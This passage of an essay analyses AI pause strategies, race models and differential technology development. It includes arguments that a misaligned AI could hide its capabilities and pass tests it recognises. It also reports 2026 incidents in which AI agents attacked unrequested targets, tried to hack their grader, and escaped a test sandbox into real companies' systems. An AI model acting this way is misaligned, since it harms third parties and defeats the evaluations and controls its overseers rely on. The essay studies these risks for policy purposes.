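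| Scenario | Pause without tests | Pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI ready now | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| AGI due in five years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |

Tests shorten the pause in the first scenario and lengthen it in the second, but people are better off with tests in both. The averages also cover a wide range of pauses. In the second scenario, the expected pause is under five months if the starting risk is 1%, and 5.6 years if it is 99%.

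These tests are crude because a system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten. A few passes can rule out a terrible system but can't distinguish between these two. Bostrom also stresses that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

### Three ways to pause

The leading developer could use some of its lead to pause and take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. If the evidence of danger were clear enough, the rival might agree to stop too. But a leader acting alone can't pause for much longer than its lead. When Bostrom wrote, it was unclear who was ahead, and any lead amounted to a few months.

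A national moratorium could last longer, perhaps too long, especially if a popular movement against AI had stigmatized the idea of superintelligence. An exemption for national security would push the work into military projects, with less public oversight, more emphasis on destructive uses and a greater risk that a small group would use AI to seize power. Other work might move abroad or underground, to less careful developers. A government could instead allow deployment once a system met a safety standard. Bostrom thinks that this might be better in theory, but that officials would struggle to define the standard precisely enough.

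An international ban with good inspections would reduce the danger from military exemptions and work moving abroad. If inspections were poor, only countries that had refused to join or were cheating would still be developing AI, and accusations of cheating could start a conflict. With very good inspections, the ban might become permanent, or the body enforcing it might become a global tyranny.

Bostrom says that a permanent ban could come about through repeated delays, much as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whenever the launch date arrived, the people in charge would decide to wait a little longer. Competition would probably prevent this among rival companies, but an international body with wide discretion would have no competitors. He suggests a more limited option if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced. Both could suspend large training runs for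 a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

Any of these pauses would prolong the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI that better AI might reduce, and computing power could build up in the meantime. A campaign for a pause might also provoke AI companies to band together and play down the risks, although it could bring in more money for safety research even if it failed.

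Bostrom also warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If people ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, those who made them may lose credibility. The 2023 open letter on AI is a partial test of this. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, reports that people who warned of extinction gradually came to be disparaged as "AI doomers". But by September 2026, Musk and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported some kind of slowdown, so any damage the letter did was not lasting.

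### When a race uses up the lead

How much of its lead a developer can give up for safety depends on what its rivals would do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an FHI technical report, analyses this with the race model that Bostrom later used in *Superintelligence*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

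Suppose everyone knows everyone's ability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. The second team can win only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to let the leader win as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which means that *s* can be no higher than Δ/*e*. If the leader takes more precautions than that, the second team has a reason to overtake it. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero if the lead is larger than the enmity:

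| Lead, compared with the cost of full precautions | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and full precautions take 15 months, close to the 1.3-year pause that often comes out best in Bostrom's 2026 model. The lead then covers a fifth of the time needed, so if the rivals are bitter enemies, the leader can take only a fifth of the precautions. It can take all of them only if enmity is 0.2 or less, because the rival would then prefer a safe victory for the leader to a risky one of its own. Reducing hostility can therefore help a late pause as much as extending the lead.

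More competitors usually raise the risk, because the best two teams are likely to be closer in ability. If abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the average risk from 67% to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also increase the risk. If two teams with an enmity of 1 don't know anyone's ability, including their own, the average risk is 50% instead of 67%, because they can't tell whether the race is close.

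In the model, precautions only slow a developer down. Dario Amodei (2026) disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says that when Anthropic hires people who chose it for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" could offset some of the pressure in the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes other companies to race. A company can evidently compete on safety practices that take little time, but it is much less clear that the same incentive would make it accept a year's delay.

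### The case for stopping earlier

People who want to stop earlier doubt that anyone will pause at the right moment. Bostrom's model has a single launch, but he accepts that deployment may happen in many small steps, so it might not be obvious when phase 2 has begun. Häggström points out that a misaligned AI may understand its situation well enough to hide its intentions or capabilities. Developers could then miss the start of phase 2 entirely.

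Hidden intentions would also undermine the tests. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5% risk or an 80% risk, and safety doesn't improve between tests. With tests like Bostrom's, three passes in a row would leave less than a 1% chance that the system had the 80% risk. If the more dangerous system could recognize a test and pass nine times out of ten, that chance would be 46%.

Another problem, which Bostrom's main model leaves out, is that an AGI may be dangerous before anyone deploys it. If the risk starts at 20%, a 1.3-year pause just before AGI arrives, while the risk falls by 10% a year, lowers it to 17.4%, and an equally long pause just after lowers it to 10.5%. The late pause is still better unless keeping the system in the laboratory carries more than about an 8% chance of catastrophe. That threshold is high, so this objection alone doesn't defeat the case for a 1.3-year late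 pause.

The more important disagreement is about how long the pause has to be. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even if developers use AI to speed up safety research. Because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, he thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they can without losing.

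Bostrom's own figures support Lifland on the time required. Reducing a 20% risk to 1% after AGI arrives would take about 96 years with the faster rate in stage 2c, because progress slows to 2% a year after the first six years. Bostrom can recommend a short pause because, from the person-affecting perspective, people should launch at a risk much higher than 1%. They therefore disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable, which evidence about safety research can't settle.

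### The stoppages of 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable, equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that Claude also broke out of a supposedly sealed test environment and got into the systems of three real companies.

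These incidents support the case for stopping earlier. The harm came during testing, which is what researchers would be doing in phase 2, and the agents went well beyond their task even though they were much less capable than a superintelligence.

Several pauses followed. In August, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, for about two weeks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold while it added new safeguards. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn tasks by trial and error. In late September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

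These were pauses of Bostrom's first kind, since each company acted alone. They show that competing companies will stop for a few weeks after something has visibly gone wrong, but they are weak evidence that a company would stop for a year because of a danger that only its own tests had revealed.

### A request for a year or two

In September, Amodei called for slower progress but not a halt to training. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

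He gives the same reason as Bostrom for not having paused earlier. He says nobody in 2023 would have known what to do with the extra time, because studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that today's models offer an almost endless supply of insights. If he is right, some of the fast progress that Bostrom expects in phase 2 is already possible before AGI. That weakens the case for rushing through the rest of phase 1 and makes a slowdown now more useful than Bostrom's model implies.

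Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. But Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The United States and China later agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much more limited than a joint pause.

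In his second essay, dated November, Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that he believed people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever believed otherwise. He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic would experiment with a 14-day waiting period.

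The waiting period would gain much less time than Amodei had asked for in September. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a model, by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. These figures come from his group's uncertain model. They suggest that gaining a year would take either a much longer waiting period or limits on AI research itself.

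In December, Mowshowitz wrote that companies were not giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. A better reason for keeping some things private, based on the race model, is that an evaluator who reveals that a rival is only weeks behind could make the race more dangerous. Confirming that the rival is taking precautions, however, makes it easier for everyone to slow down.

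## Whether anyone can change the order

Every proposal so far assumes that somebody can change when a technology arrives. One objection is that many groups pursue any valuable technology, so if one stops, the others carry on. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1% chance a year of making some invention. The average wait is about ten years. If one laboratory quits, the wait rises to about eleven years, or less if its staff join a rival. With only two laboratories, each with a 5% chance a year, one quitting would double the wait to twenty years.

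Honest mistakes make restraint harder still. Sandberg points to the "unilateralist's curse", which applies when any one group can affect everybody by acting alone, for example by publishing a dangerous secret. If twenty well-meaning groups decide independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Treaties could restrain everyone at once. But *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) argues that countries rarely cooperate firmly on new technologies, because they are uncertain about the effects and differ in what they can build. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes the resulting temptation to deploy a risky technology early, before a competitor benefits from going first.

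### A small change in relative speed

Bostrom replied in 2002, and still held in 2014, that people can change the order by altering how fast one technology advances relative to another, without stopping either. Suppose a danger is ten years away and the defence against it twelve. If funders speed up the defence by 10% and regulators slow the danger by 10%, the defence arrives after 10.9 years and the danger after 11.1. But if the defence were thirty years away, its developers would have to work three times as fast to catch up.

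Small fields are the easiest to speed up. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put spending on technical research into AI misuse and misalignment at roughly $100 million a year in 2025. Another $100 million would have doubled that, and is about 0.01% of what the world now spends each year on AI chips and data centres. Doubling the money wouldn't double the progress, because trained researchers are scarce, but it would surely change the relative speed of safety research and AI development more than adding or removing $100 million of chips.

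The forum post *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* suggests speeding up the protective work whenever the dangerous work speeds up. For instance, a government could commit in advance to raise safety funding each time AI passes some test of ability. This would help even if the government's forecasts of AI were wrong, as long as the extra money produced results quickly enough.

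### Second-guessing

Anyone who can influence timing may be tempted to do it deviously. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns about "second-guessing" arguments for doing something harmful because other people will supposedly react to it well. One example was Drexler's case for starting nanotechnology research early. Another is the argument that people should welcome a moderate disaster because it would frighten governments into preparing for a worse one.

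Bostrom doesn't rule out that such a plan could work, but his main worry is moral. If people hide their reasons for backing policies, it becomes harder to find out what anyone really thinks, and people take honest warnings less seriously.

Past public reactions also give these plans little support. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to several pauses in AI work, but they lasted only weeks. Covid killed millions of people, and Ord was disappointed by how little governments then spent on preventing the next pandemic. Someone who had let either event happen in order to teach the public would have caused certain harm without knowing whether the public would learn from it.

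### A version for funders and governments

In 2022, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, tried to turn Bostrom's idea into something that research funders and governments could use. The paper took shape at FHI, and its five authors included Sandberg and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI. They ask which technologies change the risks from other technologies, and they sort them by how they do it:

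- **Risk-increasing technologies** do gradual, hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe. Research that makes a pathogen more transmissible is an example.
- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture does this to a coal plant, and electronic locks do it to a nuclear weapon.
- **Defensive technologies** reduce the danger without modifying its source, as a vaccine does.
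- **Substitute technologies** provide much the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

A funder can use this approach only if it can predict what a technology will do and change its timing relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help late in the spread of some harmful technologies. But according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, they think it may be difficult to delay a technology or make it safer unless one developer, or a handful who coordinate, is in the lead.

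Their claims became more modest with each version. In 2022 they proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. In the 2023 revision, Sandberg and his co-authors called the approach one lens for finding options and said it was no substitute for wider governance. Sandbrink's *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the peer-reviewed version, renamed the idea but kept both qualifications.

A protective technology can be ready on time and still fail because the people who have to use it don't want it. The United States began to require electronic locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented them and took years to adopt them. The forces may have deliberately set the codes to a row of zeros.

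### What has become of earlier bans

Sandberg also collected historical attempts to control technologies. These are five of them:

| Technology | Attempted control | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Secrecy, control of materials, political pressure | Slower spread than most experts expected | Costly materials and large plants |
| Blinding laser weapons | Treaty protocol of 1995, before any use in battle | Little interest since, though weapons that dazzle people exist | Few governments wanted them |
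| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in most countries | The bans appear to have worked | Very low demand |
| Strong encryption | US export controls in the 1990s | Worldwide use | High demand, and software is easy to copy |
| Margarine | Canadian ban from 1886 to 1949 | Eventual legalization | The ban mainly protected dairy farmers |

Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes and enforces the decision. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective.

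His sample is biased in both directions. If people abandon an idea early enough, historians may never hear of it, so successful restraint is probably underrepresented. But people can also credit a ban when the technology just didn't work. A 1977 convention prohibits the military use of weather modification, and no army has a useful weather weapon, but the methods armies had tried before then were unreliable anyway.

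The clearest failure was the US government's attempt to restrict encryption. It feared that criminals and hostile states would use strong encryption, so it let companies export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. In 1997 a student with a network of about 250 computers broke one of these keys in three and a half hours. Every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key would have taken the same computers about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. Foreign customers wanted the longer keys. The mathematics was public, and programmers abroad could write or copy the software. Supporters of one program, PGP, exported its source code as a printed book, and volunteers overseas scanned it into a computer. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

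The controls were meant to slow a risky technology, but they also weakened a protective one for two decades. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption, and that attackers could trick a browser into using it.

Training a leading AI model requires large, expensive data centres that inspectors could find, much as they could find nuclear weapons facilities. But anyone can copy the finished model as easily as encryption software, so control is more promising before training than after release. Control is also difficult because demand is very strong and no single authority governs the companies and countries involved.

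The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too readily in his 2002 paper. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Nielsen compares a ban to the locks on his house, which are worth having although they wouldn't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition made some kinds of nuclear power so expensive that nobody developed them, even though no law banned them. He also cites ASML's near-monopoly on advanced chipmaking machines, which the United States has used since 2018 to restrict sales to China, and thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. A delay that long could be enough to change the order in which technologies arrive, even if the same ones were eventually invented.

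### How solar power moved forward

Sandbrink and colleagues use low-emission energy, such as solar power, as their main historical example of success. Solar panels were initially far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. Governments and enthusiasts paid for research and bought panels anyway, at first because they expected fossil fuels to run out and later because of pollution and climate change.

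Those purchases made later panels cheaper. Sandberg cites Swanson's law, the observation that the price of a panel falls about 20% each time the total number ever shipped doubles. After ten doublings, a panel costs about a tenth of its original price (0.8¹⁰). Cheaper panels attract more buyers, so the next doubling comes sooner.

This feedback made the early spending so effective. Suppose total shipments double every three years, and a government makes a single purchase as large as all shipments so far. The price immediately falls to where it would have been three years later. If nobody else buys more in response, this three-year lead shrinks to about six months after nine years, because by then the purchase is a small part of the total. If the lower price brings in new customers, much of the lead can last.

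Solar power still came too late to prevent more than a century of heavy coal use. Coal is also easier to replace than superintelligence would be, because electricity is the same whether it comes from coal or the sun. A substitute for superintelligence would have to provide cures and wealth, and perhaps military advantage, without the danger. Narrower AI systems might provide some of that, but their developers would have to persuade customers and governments not to want the rest.

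### When one result serves both sides

Solar power is easy to call protective, but Nielsen doubts that funders can reliably judge whether technologies that do not exist yet will be. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would make the United States more willing to strike first, even though a shield sounds defensive. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or let companies and governments influence users' thoughts. Even a vaccine can serve an attack if the attacker immunizes its own side first.

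Nielsen's most awkward example is superintelligence, which Bostrom listed in 2002 among the technologies most worth promoting for safety. Nielsen suspects few people would now agree. He also thinks some work on AI safety has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. One likely case is training models on human ratings of their answers, a method that safety researchers helped develop and that then made chatbots much better products.

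Past experts have made worse errors. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who worked in the 1960s on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design a stealth bomber.

A discovery that speeds up both a danger and the defence against it can still be worth having. Take again a danger ten years away and a defence twelve years away. If the discovery brings the danger forward by two years and the defence by three, the unprotected period shrinks from two years to one, although the danger comes sooner. If it brings the danger forward by three years and the defence by two, the unprotected period grows to three years. Researchers could honestly describe the discovery as defensive in both cases, so a funder needs to estimate both effects rather than rely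 on that description.

Sandberg thinks such estimates are easier when the risk follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs before anybody built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly finds that societies have managed risks better when they understood how the harm would occur, even if the technology was new. By that standard, it is easy to classify work that makes a pathogen more transmissible, but very hard to classify a general advance in AI.

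Sandberg thinks the unilateralist's curse can help protective projects, because a useful project needs only one funder to start it, even if others don't recognize its value. If each of twenty funders independently has a 5% chance of backing it, the chance that at least one will is 64%. But a project wrongly labelled protective also needs only one funder. Nielsen therefore recommends repeated, independent assessments from varied sources, and wonders whether prediction markets could help.

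### What markets reward

Nielsen's larger criticism concerns institutions. He argues that markets supply safety well when customers face an immediate and obvious risk. For example, the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never really recovered after three of them crashed within a year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft.

There is good evidence for this effect in medicine. In late 2009, news spread that some CT scanners had exposed patients to far too much radiation. A VoxEU column on innovation in such devices estimates that patenting of risk-reducing technologies then rose by more than 100% relative to the comparison group. The number of new radiation devices also rose by about 30% relative to medical devices that don't use radiation. Inventors evidently changed direction without slowing down, as differential development requires. But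 the scanners were already in use, and the harm was easy to recognize.

Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over people who never bought the product. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, chemicals that seemed safer. CFCs were safer for the people who owned the refrigerators, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects everyone. Governments had to agree on a treaty before industry replaced them.

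Existential risk is an extreme case, since a company's customers can't punish it after a catastrophe that kills them. Nielsen suggests taxing risky work and finding better ways to pay for public goods. Both could change relative speed across a whole industry, which a single charitable grant can't do. But a tax needs some measure of the danger, which brings back the classification problem.

He also observes that differential development assumes more technology will solve the problems technology causes. This approach shifts power towards the people who build and fund technology, and others may reasonably object. *Thinking Out Loud* adds that protection can move risk onto someone else, as when a flood barrier increases erosion on the neighbour's land.

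### Programmes that try to get there first

Several programmes now try to build defences before the danger arrives. The most advanced example Sandberg gives is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption in use today. The American standards agency NIST published its first finished replacements in August 2024, before anybody had publicly built such a machine. The replacements are not yet fully in use, because organizations have to update a great deal of old software. In the meantime, spies can store messages sent with the old encryption to read later.

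For AI, IFP runs The Launch Sequence, a collection of proposed projects that draws on differential technology development and on "defensive acceleration", a similar idea associated with the programmer Vitalik Buterin. When IFP published the collection's introduction, the projects still needed people to build them, so the collection is not evidence that the approach works.

IFP's best precedent is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, which it credits with helping to produce a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed. That credit needs qualifying, because Pfizer, which sold the first fully approved mRNA vaccine, took a large advance order from the programme but no research money. Still, guaranteeing a purchase is one of the tools a government can use. It is less clear whether governments would spend on that scale before a disaster, since Warp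 Speed began after the virus had spread around the world.

IFP objects that the original idea of differential development is based only on risks and neglects the benefits of progress. It cites an estimate that a set of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. The objection is a little unfair to Bostrom, whose 2002 definition already called for speeding up beneficial technologies in general. But IFP is right that delaying AI that could help develop those medicines has a real downside.

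IFP recommends different tactics for different dangers. In computer security, defenders can use the same AI as attackers and install the resulting fixes quickly, so speeding up defence may be enough. In biology, defences spread slowly, so IFP also recommends controls on who can order synthetic DNA.

Sometimes building the defence early would be wasteful. Mathematically proving that all the software behind power grids and other critical systems is secure would be extremely expensive today, but better AI might suddenly make it affordable. IFP would rather track AI's progress and fix slow government purchasing rules now, so that agencies can install the safer software as soon as it exists.
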